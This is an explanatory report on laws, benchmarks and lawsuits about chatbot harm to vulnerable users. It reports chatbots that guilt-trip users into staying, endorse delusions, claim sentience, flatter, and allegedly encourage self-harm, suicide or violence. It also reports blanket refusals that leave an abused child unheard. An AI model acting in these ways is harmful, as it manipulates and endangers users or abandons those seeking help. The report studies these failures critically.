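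**Banning chatbots from pressuring users to stay** has better experimental support. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on popular companion apps and found that chatbots answered about two-fifths of them with a manipulative tactic, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving. In experiments with American adults, manipulative replies produced up to 14 times as much further engagement as neutral ones. Removing manipulative replies should therefore make it easier to leave a conversation, although the experiments did not measure whether people became less dependent on the chatbot.

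Crisis response under Adam's Law begins with a referral to a hotline. If the operator identifies a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must also either alert a linked parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line. A direct connection is better than displaying a number because a desperate teenager has fewer steps to take, though nobody has shown how many more teenagers would use it.

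**Parental alerts** address the situation Adam's father described, in which a family doesn't know that a child is suicidal. The July draft of SB 1119 would have required an alert within 12 hours of signs of substantial risk. In most cases, the final law lets the operator offer the crisis line instead. It also prohibits alerts that might put the child in serious danger, for example from an abusive parent.

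Teenagers can avoid alerts by not linking a parent's account, but then they cannot change the default settings. A 15-year-old who wants to use the chatbot for more than two hours a day must have a parent's account linked, which gives some families a reason to set up the alerts before a crisis. There is no good evidence yet on how often alerts prevent harm, or how often they lead teenagers to hide what they feel.

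### Tests of chatbot behaviour

Researchers can measure whether a redesign changes a chatbot's replies much sooner than whether it prevents injuries. DelusionEval tests chatbots' replies using real conversations from 18 people who reported psychological harm. Researchers selected 677 conversation histories (589 unique) of up to 20 messages, each chosen to illustrate one of 16 behaviours. They gave each model a history ending with a user's message and asked it to reply. Every test used the original conversation, so the model never built on its replies from earlier tests. Another language model judged whether each reply showed the behaviour.

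The table gives the percentage of replies that showed four of the behaviours. A lower figure is better in every column except the last.

| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Misrepresented its sentience | Expressed romantic interest | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original conversations | 85.4 | 81.1 | 90.8 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 36.7 | 45.4 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 13.9 | 21.1 | 70.0 |
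| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 27.3 | 31.1 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 50.2 | 59.2 | 37.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 66.2 | 71.9 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0 | 10.9 | 10.7 | 5.7 |

Comparing a new model with the original conversations would exaggerate its progress, because researchers chose those conversations for their bad replies. Most came from GPT-4o, which did much better when tested again. Comparing the second and third rows is fairer and still shows a large improvement. However, OpenAI's models did not improve steadily. GPT-4 Turbo, which is older than GPT-4o, endorsed delusions in only 18.5% of replies.

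One overall score would be misleading. Qwen3.5-9B, a small Chinese model, rarely endorsed delusions but hardly ever discouraged self-harm. If a law required only less sycophancy, a chatbot could comply and still do little for a suicidal user.

DelusionEval may underestimate the problem in real products because it did not include the memory and instructions they often add. The judging software also makes mistakes, and 18 people cannot represent all users. Moore and colleagues warn that a good score does not make a model clinically safe.

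A second test, from *Eudaimonia* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), covers more ordinary conversations. It is based on a design code that the researchers wrote with advice from more than 30 psychologists, safety staff at AI companies, and lawyers involved in chatbot lawsuits. The code's three principles are that a chatbot should be open about not being human, protect relationships between people, and not prolong conversations beyond what the user needs. The test uses 969 opening messages, a third of them written by real ChatGPT users and the rest adapted from real messages. It checks each reply only against the requirements that an older model broke when answering the same message, for a total of 3,147 checks.

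Of the 26 models tested, Grok-4.7 did best, failing 13.8% of the checks. GPT-6-Astra failed 19.2% and Claude-Opus-5.5 failed 28.6%. Grok-3, released 19 months before Grok-4.7, failed 67.3%, the worst result. The leading models were therefore not held back by technical limits, and a company could change its chatbot's social behaviour quickly. DeepSeek's and Alibaba's open-weight models, which anyone can download, still failed around 60%.

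But even Grok-4.7 failed 53.1% of the checks on whether it disclosed that it was an AI when the user seemed to treat it as a person. Failure rates also rose in longer conversations. The researchers selected messages likely to provoke a failure, so these percentages do not describe everyday use.

For a study in *JAMA Psychiatry*, Shen, Jutla and colleagues at Columbia University wrote 79 messages that a person with psychosis might send, and paired each with a similar message that had no psychotic content. In August 2025 they gave both sets to GPT-5, GPT-4o and the free version of ChatGPT, and clinicians rated the replies. All three gave inappropriate replies far more often to the psychotic messages, and the free version did worst. If that pattern persists, safeguards in the paid product will not protect many of the people who need them. The study tested single messages, so it probably missed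 problems that develop over a long conversation.

All three studies measure what chatbots write, not harm to users. GPT-5.4 endorsed delusions about one-thirtieth as often as GPT-4o, but that does not mean it causes proportionally fewer psychotic episodes, or that GPT-4o caused any. Huang and colleagues describe the behaviours they count as precursors of harm, and note that measuring harm would require following users over time.

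The tests are still useful for enforcement. Adam's Law requires each risk assessment to cite the public tests that the operator consulted, and an operator that used only public tests must explain why. This is sensible because a company can train a model to pass a published test. Huang and colleagues keep 229 longer conversations secret for this reason. But the law does not set a pass mark, so an operator could report a poor score and still release the chatbot if its precautions seemed reasonable.

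### Can a law define sycophancy?

Lawmakers have struggled to define when agreement becomes excessive. The industry coalition opposing AB 1064 raised the case of a seven-year-old who asks about Santa Claus. Telling the child the truth would be unkind, yet the bill counted validation at the expense of accuracy as sycophancy. The July draft of SB 1119 based its definition instead on whether validation served to increase engagement and was likely to impair the user's autonomy. An operator would have found that hard to apply to a single reply.

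Adam's Law instead prohibits "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". This is easier to apply, because people can usually recognise gushing praise for an ordinary school essay. But it leaves out agreement, which matters most for delusions. If a boy writes that his neighbours are spying on him and the chatbot calmly agrees, it has not praised him. Nothing else among the 14 behaviours clearly covers that reply, although the risk assessment might.

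New York's ban on "sycophancy" could cover chatbots that affirm users' delusions, but the law does not define the word. A better rule might name the dangerous cases, for example by requiring reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from confirming that a user is being persecuted, has a divine mission or should stop taking medication. Such a list would be incomplete, but operators could test for everything on it. It would also need exceptions, such as for users who really are being stalked.

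### When a refusal leaves a child alone

Strict rules encourage operators to make their chatbots refuse any risky subject. For *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 social workers, therapists and other professionals who work with young people, and showed them chatbot replies to invented messages about problems such as abuse, bullying and eating disorders. The professionals preferred replies that clarified the danger, asked about the situation and directed the young person to someone they trusted. They also identified replies that seemed appropriate but could make matters worse.

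A chatbot's refusal can harm a child who has finally told someone about abuse, because the child may take it as a sign that nobody wants to hear. This is a good reason not to measure safety by how often a chatbot refuses, but it isn't a reason to reject design rules, which can require a useful reply. Adam's Law explicitly allows age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying. It prohibits encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, but the chatbot can still answer sympathetically.

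New York's law fits the professionals' advice less well, because a chatbot that asks a withdrawn child how things are at home might be asking an unsolicited emotional question. In the interviews, adults judged replies to single messages, so the results show what experienced people think would help, but not what happened to any child.

### Adults who want a warm companion

Many adults like the qualities that these laws restrict. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the more reserved GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. Some users had lost a companion they talked to every day, and a law that forced the same change on everyone would not account for that loss.

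Neither state's law does this to adults whose age the operator has established. An early draft of SB 1119 was less clear, and CalChamber (2026), which represents California businesses, objected in an April letter that some duties applied to "users" and could therefore cover adults. Under the final law, those duties cover adults only if an operator chooses to treat everyone as a child. The design code by Huang and colleagues also lets an informed adult override its defaults, for example by asking for roleplay.

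Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) found in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic* that models they trained to be warmer made more factual errors and were more likely to confirm a user's false belief, especially when the user seemed sad. Chatbots may still be able to combine warmth and honesty, but operators will have to train and test for both. An adult who chooses a warm companion has not necessarily chosen one that will support a delusion, so there is a case for keeping safeguards against confirming false beliefs on for everyone.

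### Free-speech objections

Rules about what a chatbot may write are also the most open to a First Amendment challenge. New York prohibits outputs framed as personal opinions. A court could easily treat that as a content restriction and apply strict scrutiny, a test that most laws fail. Even after the early ruling in Megan Garcia's case, it is still unsettled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech.

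Two decisions by the federal appeals court that covers California suggest which design rules are more likely to be upheld in court. According to ungovr's *California*, the court in September 2025 left most of the state's law on addictive social media feeds in effect but blocked its requirement to hide like and share counts by default. In March 2026, the court kept the block on another California law's restrictions on data use and "dark patterns" (manipulative designs) because they were too vague.

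Limits on session length, notifications and memory therefore seem easier to defend in court than a ban on flattery. They control how the product works regardless of what the chatbot writes, and an operator can tell whether it has complied. Adam's Law also bans dark patterns, but only in the design of its required safety features and controls, which makes the term less vague. New York's ban on sycophancy is at greater legal risk because it does not define the term, although New York is in a different federal circuit, whose courts do not have to follow these decisions.

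States have a stronger argument when a chatbot makes false claims about itself. A company has little constitutional right to mislead customers about what it is selling, so a state could argue that banning chatbots from sincerely claiming to be human or a licensed therapist is ordinary consumer protection. This argument would not justify banning a fictional character who says "I'm alive" in a story the user asked for. Both laws let their other rules survive if a court strikes one down, so a successful challenge to the rules on flattery would not necessarily end the limits on memory or the duty to respond to a crisis.

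## Duty of care and product liability

General law already lets people sue over injuries that a company or its product caused, so the families did not have to wait for statutes on chatbot design. Most of their lawsuits make several claims that each need different proof, and a court can dismiss one and let the others proceed.

### Four kinds of claim

| Claim | What the plaintiff must prove | Likely difficulty in a chatbot case |
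|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company had a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the injury | Whether the duty extends to a user's self-harm |
| Strict liability for a design defect | The chatbot is a product, and a defect in its design caused the injury | Separating the design from the words |
| Failure to warn | The company did not warn of a risk it knew or should have known about, and a warning would have prevented the injury | Whether the user or a parent would have acted on it |
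| Consumer deception | The company made a claim likely to mislead a reasonable consumer; a private plaintiff must usually also show a loss | Separating specific safety claims from vague advertising |

Under strict liability, a company is liable for a defective product even if it was careful, whereas negligence depends on how the company behaved. When the victim has died, relatives can bring a survival action, which pursues the claim the victim could have brought, and a wrongful-death action for their own loss.

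Some plaintiffs have added less common claims, such as negligence per se. Under this California doctrine, a defendant is presumed negligent if it broke a law meant to prevent the kind of harm that followed. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), four of the first eight suits proposed for coordination against OpenAI rely on the state's crime of deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. Proving intent is an obstacle, because the families would have to show that the company or its staff meant to aid or encourage suicide.

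In Edelson PC's complaint *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a woman alleges that her former boyfriend harassed her with ChatGPT's help. One of her claims is negligent entrustment, for which the usual example is lending a car to someone who is obviously drunk. The claim suits her case because OpenAI allegedly flagged the man's account as dangerous and then restored it.

### When a design is defective

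In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court gave plaintiffs two ways to prove a design defect. One is the consumer-expectation test, under which a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. The Raines allege that a chatbot their son used for homework discouraged him from letting his family see his distress, and a jury could easily decide that parents don't expect a homework helper to do that.

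But the same court held in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) that this test applies only where people know from everyday experience how safe a product should be. OpenAI could argue that people have no settled expectations about how a language model behaves after hundreds of messages.

The risk-utility test weighs the dangers of a design against its benefits. A jury considers how serious and likely the harm is, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost and what users would have lost. In California, the plaintiff only has to show that the design caused the injury, and the company must then prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. This is easier for plaintiffs than the Restatement's rule, which makes them prove that a reasonable alternative existed.

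Suppose a chatbot gives a hotline number when a user says they want to die, then goes back to its romantic role. An alternative design would drop the role, offer to connect the user to a crisis line, and keep replying briefly and sympathetically. The test compares the two designs, so the general usefulness of chatbots does not count in favour of the first. With invented figures, the comparison might look like this:

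- The alternative prevents 20 deaths a year, but five other people die whom a longer conversation would have helped. On balance it saves 15 lives.
- At $13 million per life, which is close to the value US transport regulators use, that is worth $195 million.
- The alternative costs $5 million a year to run. It also wrongly interrupts ten million conversations, and if each interruption costs the user $2 in annoyance, that adds $20 million.

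The alternative design brings $195 million in benefits for $25 million in costs, so the original design is defective. The alternative would be worth adopting even if it saved only a net two lives. Jurors would weigh the same costs and benefits without doing the calculation.

Most of the argument would be about how many lives an alternative design would save, because nobody has measured how many suicidal users a longer conversation helps or harms. A design that simply ended the conversation might lead to as many deaths as it prevented, and a company would then have a good defence for not adopting it.

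The feasibility of a safer design is easier to show, because GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm more than twice as often as GPT-4o in the DelusionEval tests. But OpenAI can answer that in 2024 it did not know how to build the later model.

Courts differ on whether a jury may hear about safety changes a manufacturer made later. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court let plaintiffs in strict-liability cases use such changes as evidence. Federal courts generally exclude changes made after the injury as proof of a defect, unless the company disputes that they were feasible.

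National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) raises a difficulty peculiar to AI, which is that no engineer wrote the sentence that did the harm. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that developers have no precise idea why a model chooses certain words. However, a plaintiff doesn't have to explain the model's wording to challenge OpenAI's decisions to train it on users' ratings and give it a memory, and experts can compare how different versions answer the same message.

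### Is a chatbot a product?

Strict liability applies only to products, and courts have usually not counted ideas and information as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms. The federal appeals court that covers California refused to hold the publisher strictly liable, because the information in a book is not a product.

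Judge Anne Conway made a similar distinction in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the case over Sewell Setzer's death. She ruled that Character.AI was a product where the claims arose "from defects in the Character A.I. app rather than ideas or expressions". She cited design features such as the lack of age checks and of ways to report a problem.

In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman calls this distinction illusory. He argues that nobody can describe such an app's defects without discussing what it writes, and that designing an app is a form of expression.

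His objection is weakest for missing features, since a court can establish that an app had no age check without reading any messages. It is stronger for sycophancy because flattery consists of words, even though it results from a training decision that affects millions of conversations. If courts class sycophancy as expression, plaintiffs could still bring strict liability claims over memory or missing crisis controls, but not over sycophancy itself, the feature most closely linked to delusions.

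Judges have also disagreed about social media. In 2023 a California court dismissed a negligent-design claim because Facebook was more like a service than a product, while a federal court examined each disputed feature separately. OpenAI's own filings call ChatGPT "a software-based service", as National Law Review points out. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), from a University of Minnesota law journal, it is unclear whether strict liability will extend to language models. Ordinary negligence does not require a product, so the families could still have a case if they lose this argument.

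### Is its output protected speech?

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred the suit, as it had barred similar claims against other media for decades. Conway declined at that early stage to treat Character.AI's output as speech, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive it, according to the Free Speech Center. FIRE, a free-speech group, calls her analysis of the issue cursory in its account of the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), published by AEI, a conservative think tank, also calls the ruling mistaken.

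The older cases favour chatbot companies. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeals court rejected a claim by the parents of a 19-year-old who killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne. But Osbourne recorded his songs for the public, whereas a chatbot writes its reply for one person, who may have just said he is suicidal.

*State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), a closer case, concerned a man who posed online as a suicidal nurse and urged people to kill themselves. Minnesota's Supreme Court struck down the state's ban on encouraging or advising suicide but upheld its ban on assisting it, even when the assistance consists of words.

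If other courts followed that approach, they would protect information about suicide methods less than gloomy conversation. This would help Adam Raine's parents, who allege that ChatGPT gave him such information. It would help less in the case of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no known mental health problems. His lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) allege that ChatGPT led him, through philosophical conversations, to believe that life was suffering and death was freedom.

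OpenAI has a separate defence under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for content that other people provide. This defence seems weak for text that ChatGPT generates, although OpenAI could argue that the user's prompts supplied the dangerous ideas.

No appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling. A defendant cannot automatically appeal at that stage, and the trial court refused permission in July 2025. The parties settled in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause (JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026)). The defendants also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC 17 News.

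Conway ruled only partly in the family's favor, dismissing the claims against Google's parent company, Alphabet, and the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Transparency Coalition's *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025).

### Does suicide break the chain of causation?

Courts traditionally regarded suicide as an independent act, so they did not hold defendants liable for earlier conduct that contributed to it. They made exceptions when the person was in the defendant's care, as in a hospital, or when the defendant had caused a mental state in which the person could not resist the impulse.

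OpenAI could cite *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988) to argue that it owes its users no more than a pastor owes the people he counsels. In that case, a 24-year-old man killed himself after receiving counselling from his pastors, and the California Supreme Court held that they had no duty to refer him to a professional. The families can reply that ChatGPT made matters worse, rather than merely failing to rescue someone. The law imposes a duty not to cause harm much more readily than a duty to rescue.

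A court can treat words alone as a cause of suicide. In *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of a young woman who had pressed her boyfriend by text and phone to kill himself. But she knew what she was doing, and the court emphasised that she had overcome his reluctance. The law does not attribute such knowledge to a chatbot, so the families have to base their case on what the company should have foreseen.

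Plaintiffs must also show that the chatbot contributed to the death. California requires it to have been a "substantial factor", though not necessarily the only one. In its answer in the Raine case, OpenAI denies causation, citing Adam's earlier risk factors and ChatGPT's many referrals to help. But ChatGPT could have been a substantial factor even if Adam was already at serious risk.

Plaintiffs who became delusional will probably need expert evidence that a chatbot can have this effect. Their lawyers assert in a motion in the Superior Court of California that chatbots "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users", which goes further than current research. It would be easier to prove that ChatGPT worsened or prolonged an illness. The chat logs help because they record everything the chatbot said to the user, and few other products leave such a complete record.

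Establishing liability takes another step when a chatbot user harms someone else. A woman suing over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI replies that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

### Do the terms of use shift the blame?

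OpenAI's answer to the Raine family's lawsuit also raises misuse and comparative fault, as summarised in Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen's Suicide*. OpenAI's terms require parental consent for users under 18 and prohibit using ChatGPT for self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, said the company was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Claims Journal, an insurance news site.

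Misuse generally defeats a product liability claim only if the company could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI will find it hard to show that misuse was unforeseeable, because its own estimates imply that about 1.2 million users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent. The defense would be stronger against a user who took elaborate steps to bypass a safeguard, but a safeguard that fails whenever a user says they are writing a story may be a defect.

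Comparative fault reduces damages but does not eliminate them. If a jury valued a family's loss at $10 million and put 20% of the fault on the user, the company would pay $8 million. Jurors would compare a 16-year-old with a reasonable person of the same age, not with an adult who had read the contract. ChatGPT's terms of use are no defence against the estate of Suzanne Adams, because she never used ChatGPT or agreed to them. California also allows bystanders to sue over defective products.

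### The eggshell skull rule

Several of the victims were unwell before they used a chatbot. Under the "eggshell skull" rule, a defendant is liable for the victim's full injury, even if the victim was unusually fragile. For example, a careless cyclist who knocks over a man with a very thin skull must pay for the fracture, even though most people would have had only a bruise.

The rule covers mental illness too. In *Steinhauser v. Hertz* (1970), a 14-year-old girl developed schizophrenia after a car crash that left her physically unhurt. A federal appeals court held that a jury could blame the crash even if she was predisposed to the illness, but could also consider the chance that she would have become ill anyway.

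Michael Lines, the Californian with bipolar disorder, could rely on this rule. If he proves that a defect in ChatGPT contributed substantially to his suicide attempt, OpenAI cannot avoid liability by showing that the same replies would not have harmed most people. OpenAI would not have to pay for the illness he already had.

The rule settles only how much a defendant owes, so foreseeability still matters in deciding whether it owes anything. Lines would first have to show that OpenAI should have foreseen this kind of harm to some of its users. A similar problem arises with allergies in product law, where a manufacturer must generally warn of an ingredient to which a substantial number of people are allergic, but not of a reaction that only one person has ever had.

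OpenAI published its estimate for possible psychosis or mania, equal to about 560,000 users a week, in October 2025, after the harms alleged in the first suits. The plaintiffs will therefore need evidence of what the company knew or should have known earlier, such as Østergaard's 2023 warning about delusions or the results of internal tests.

It is also unclear whether a company knows what a user has told its chatbot. Lines typed his diagnosis into ChatGPT, but perhaps no employee read it. Doe's case is stronger on this point because she alleges that an employee reviewed the man's account.

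### The cases now before the courts

California's coordinated proceeding, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431), began with twelve lawsuits in February 2026. Coordination lets one judge handle the evidence and legal questions the cases share, but each plaintiff must still prove their own injury. OpenAI supported coordination, while Matthew Raine and the executor of Adams's estate opposed it. They may have feared delay, since the order paused all twelve cases until the courts chose a judge to oversee them.

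In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side in the ChatGPT product liability cases, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Microsoft is a defendant alongside OpenAI. By 1 December the proceeding had grown to 33 lawsuits (Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026)), none of which has produced a verdict. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* describes families who do not yet know whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

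In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused OpenAI's request to dismiss or pause the federal claim by Soelberg's estate. OpenAI had argued that state courts were already dealing with the death of Soelberg's mother, but Seeborg found "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve the federal one, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. The ruling did not decide whether OpenAI was liable.

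On causation, he wrote that a design encouraging a user's self-harm does not necessarily encourage harm to someone else, and that the company may have known about one risk and not the other. The estates could therefore get different results from the same chat logs.

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the suits mainly accuse the company of calling ChatGPT safe, especially to parents, when it was harmful. The states also allege that ChatGPT builds dependence through sycophancy and imitated emotion, and that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. Florida's attorney general had sued in June under the state's deceptive-practices law and common law. Texas filed a consumer-protection case on 23 October (Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

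A state seeking penalties for deception doesn't generally have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, so it avoids the hardest part of the families' cases. The speech defence is also weaker, because the claims concern what OpenAI told its customers rather than what ChatGPT wrote. But a company can comply with a deception law by toning down its advertising, without making its chatbot any safer.

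### A duty enforced by a regulator

A lawsuit usually begins after someone has been hurt. A statutory duty of care lets a regulator act earlier, demand information and fine a company even if no victim can prove causation.

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires online services to assess the risks of illegal content and of content harmful to children, and to take proportionate steps against them. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. But Parliament wrote the Act mainly for social media and search engines. Ofcom said in November 2024 that the Act covers chatbots that users create and share with one another, as on Character.AI, and chatbots that search the web.

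A private conversation with a chatbot that does neither could fall outside the Act, and attached users are likely to have such conversations. In February 2026 the British government said it would bring all chatbots under the duties on illegal content. Those duties cover encouraging suicide, but agreeing with a delusion is not normally illegal.

Australia's digital duty of care, which Parliament passed in November 2026, covers chatbot providers, but it is too new for anyone to know whether it prevents harm.

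The AI LEAD Act, introduced by US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley in September 2025, would strengthen liability instead of creating a new regulator. It would define AI systems as products and let injured people, state attorneys general and the federal government sue developers for defective design or failure to warn. This would settle whether AI systems are products or services, but not the dispute over free speech. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027, when Durbin leaves the Senate.

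Regulators can also fail if they lack staff or come under political pressure. Fines go to the government, while lawsuits compensate victims and can force a company to hand over internal documents. But most cases settle, as *Garcia* did, and the public then learns little. A statutory duty can exist alongside a right to sue, and breaking the statute can serve as evidence of negligence.

### Redesign or exclusion?

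After the first lawsuits, Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chat, while OpenAI kept its teenage users and changed its product. The difference makes commercial sense if teenagers are worth more to OpenAI than to Character.AI.

Suppose a service has a million teenage users and expects to pay $30 million a year in claims over them. A redesign costs $5 million a year and reduces the claims to $10 million. With the cost of age checks left out, the annual result depends on what each teenager brings in:

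| Revenue per teenager | No change | Redesign | Exclude teenagers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $20 million loss | $5 million loss | $0 |
| $25 | $5 million loss | $10 million profit | $0 |

At $10 per teenager, the company does best by excluding teenagers, and at $25 it does best by redesigning the chatbot. This calculation omits what teenagers lose when they are excluded. A company receives nothing when its chatbot stops someone from attempting suicide, but it may have to pay when the chatbot contributes to a death. Liability therefore tends to make companies exclude more people than they should.

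This applies less to adults, because operators can check ages but can't easily tell which adults are about to become ill. If a company can't identify its vulnerable users in advance but must pay for their full injuries under the eggshell skull rule, it can reduce its liability only by changing the product for everyone or withdrawing it. Liability is therefore more likely to lead companies to redesign the product than to exclude someone like Soelberg.

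Liability may also discourage companies from looking for danger. OpenAI argues in the Florida shooting case that it could not have known, whereas in Doe's case its own warning system supplied evidence against it. Strict liability for a design defect reduces this problem because ignorance is generally not a defence. A regulator can also order a company to monitor for warning signs.

The companies that supply the underlying models might withdraw as well. Conway let Garcia's claim against Google proceed partly on the theory that Google had supplied a component of Character.AI. Goldman fears that model makers facing such claims will stop letting other companies build on their models. Something similar happened with medical implants, where Galasso and Luo found in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022) that innovation fell sharply after suppliers of the plastics used in implants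 faced a surge in liability risk. Small companion apps that run on a large company's model could lose access, including any that are safer than the large company's own chatbot.

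## Protecting the few at high risk or changing the product for everyone

When a disease affects some people more often than others, doctors can find and protect those people, or try to lower everyone's risk a little. In *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985), the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose called these the high-risk strategy and the population strategy. Applied to chatbots, barring people with bipolar disorder is a high-risk strategy, while making the chatbot less sycophantic for all users is a population strategy.

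Rose showed that many people at low risk can produce more cases than a few at high risk. In figures he cited, women under 30 had the lowest chance of having a baby with Down's syndrome, about 0.7 in 1,000, but because they had 78% of all babies, they accounted for 51% of the cases. Women aged 40 and over had nearly 20 times that risk or more, but accounted for only 13% of the cases.

The population strategy has a drawback that Rose called the prevention paradox. A measure can help a population a great deal and still offer little to each person in it. Most users would never have become delusional, so making a chatbot less flattering does not protect them, and some will miss the flattery.

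Rose also warned that a cause can be hard to see when it affects everybody. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, researchers who compared people with and without lung cancer would find only differences in susceptibility, and would conclude that the disease was genetic. Similarly, if nearly all users talk to a sycophantic chatbot, researchers who compare those who became delusional with those who stayed well could identify mental illness, isolation and lost sleep but miss the sycophancy. The fact that many victims were already vulnerable is therefore weak evidence that the product was harmless.

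### A worked example

In an invented example, a chatbot has 1,000,000 users, and a "case" is any serious injury that would not have happened without the chatbot. A high-risk group of 20,000 users face a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, which produces 20 cases a year. The other 980,000 face a yearly risk of 1 in 50,000, which adds 19.6 cases, for a total of 39.6.

The operator could screen users and exclude those who seem to be at high risk. If the screening catches 60% of the high-risk group, it excludes 12,000 people and prevents 12 cases. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the others, it excludes another 49,000 people and prevents about one more case. In total, it excludes 61,000 people, four-fifths of them by mistake, and prevents about 13 cases. Even among the 12,000 people correctly flagged, all but 12 would have come to no harm that year.

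Alternatively, the operator could redesign the chatbot. If this cut everyone's risk by 40%, it would prevent about 16 cases and exclude nobody.

The ranking reverses if the high-risk group's risk is 1 in 100 and nothing else changes:

| Yearly risk in the high-risk group | Expected cases | Prevented by exclusion | Prevented by redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 39.6 | 13 | 16 |
| 1 in 100 | 219.6 | 121 | 88 |

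The result depends on how concentrated the risk is, how well the operator can detect it, and how much the redesign achieves. Let *c* be the share of cases that come from the high-risk group, *s* the share of that group whom the screening catches, *f* the share of other users whom it wrongly flags, and *e* the proportion by which the redesign cuts risk. Exclusion prevents more cases if

*s* × *c* + *f* × (1 − *c*) > *e*.

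With the screening and redesign in the example, exclusion prevents more cases than the redesign once the high-risk group accounts for more than about 64% of cases, which happens when the risk within that group exceeds about 1 in 580. The group accounts for 51% of cases in the first row of the table and 91% in the second. But if the screening caught less than 40% of the high-risk group, the redesign would prevent more cases however concentrated the risk was. And if the redesign cut risk by less than a third, exclusion would prevent more cases even in the first row.

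*Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population*, which compares ways of reducing smoking, similarly states that the best strategy depends on the disease, how its risk factors are distributed, and the chance of achieving the reduction.

Nobody knows the value of *c*, because no study has measured how often chatbots injure people in each group. For screening by diagnosis, *s* would probably be low, because many of the patients in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* were in their first episode of psychosis. For *e*, newer models write safer replies than older ones, but it is unclear how many injuries this prevents.

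### What the calculation leaves out

Under the formula, wrongly excluding people counts in favour of exclusion, because each exclusion removes a small risk. The operator could therefore prevent all 39.6 cases by closing the service. A fair comparison also has to count what people lose when they can't use the service.

In the first row, exclusion shuts out about 4,700 people for each case it prevents. If the chatbot would protect one of those 4,700 people each year from an equally serious harm, for example by persuading a suicidal user to call someone, exclusion has no net benefit. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), a primer based on a workshop, warns against overlooking what chatbots could contribute to people's wellbeing while trying to prevent suicide.

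A redesign also has drawbacks, and they affect every user. Zulman, Vijan and colleagues (2008) simulated more than 100 million Americans with no history of heart disease in *The relative merits of population based and targeted prevention strategies*. Giving everyone a moderate treatment prevented 1.87 million heart attacks and similar events over five years, while treating only the quarter of people with the highest predicted risk prevented 1.56 million. However, treating everyone required treating 62 people for each event prevented, compared with 19 under the targeted approach. Even slight side effects greatly increased the advantage of targeting, and less accurate predictions reduced it only modestly.

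This is a serious argument against assuming that a change for everyone is always better. But doctors can predict heart disease fairly well from measurements such as blood pressure and cholesterol, and operators have nothing comparable for chatbot-linked delusions. The simulation also compared ways of giving people a treatment, whereas exclusion takes something away. For chatbots, it is most useful for deciding which changes to apply to everyone. Chatbots could stop sincerely claiming to be sentient for all users, because few would suffer from the change. Turning off memory would take more away from users, so there is a stronger case for limiting it to people with some sign of risk.

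Rose also distinguished between removing a harmful exposure and adding a protective measure. He argued that we can usually presume removal is safe, but that supporters of a new measure should have to show that it is safe. He cited a trial in which a cholesterol drug seems to have killed more people than it saved. By his reasoning, reducing a chatbot's flattery needs less proof of safety than automatically alerting a teenager's parents, which could put some teenagers in danger.

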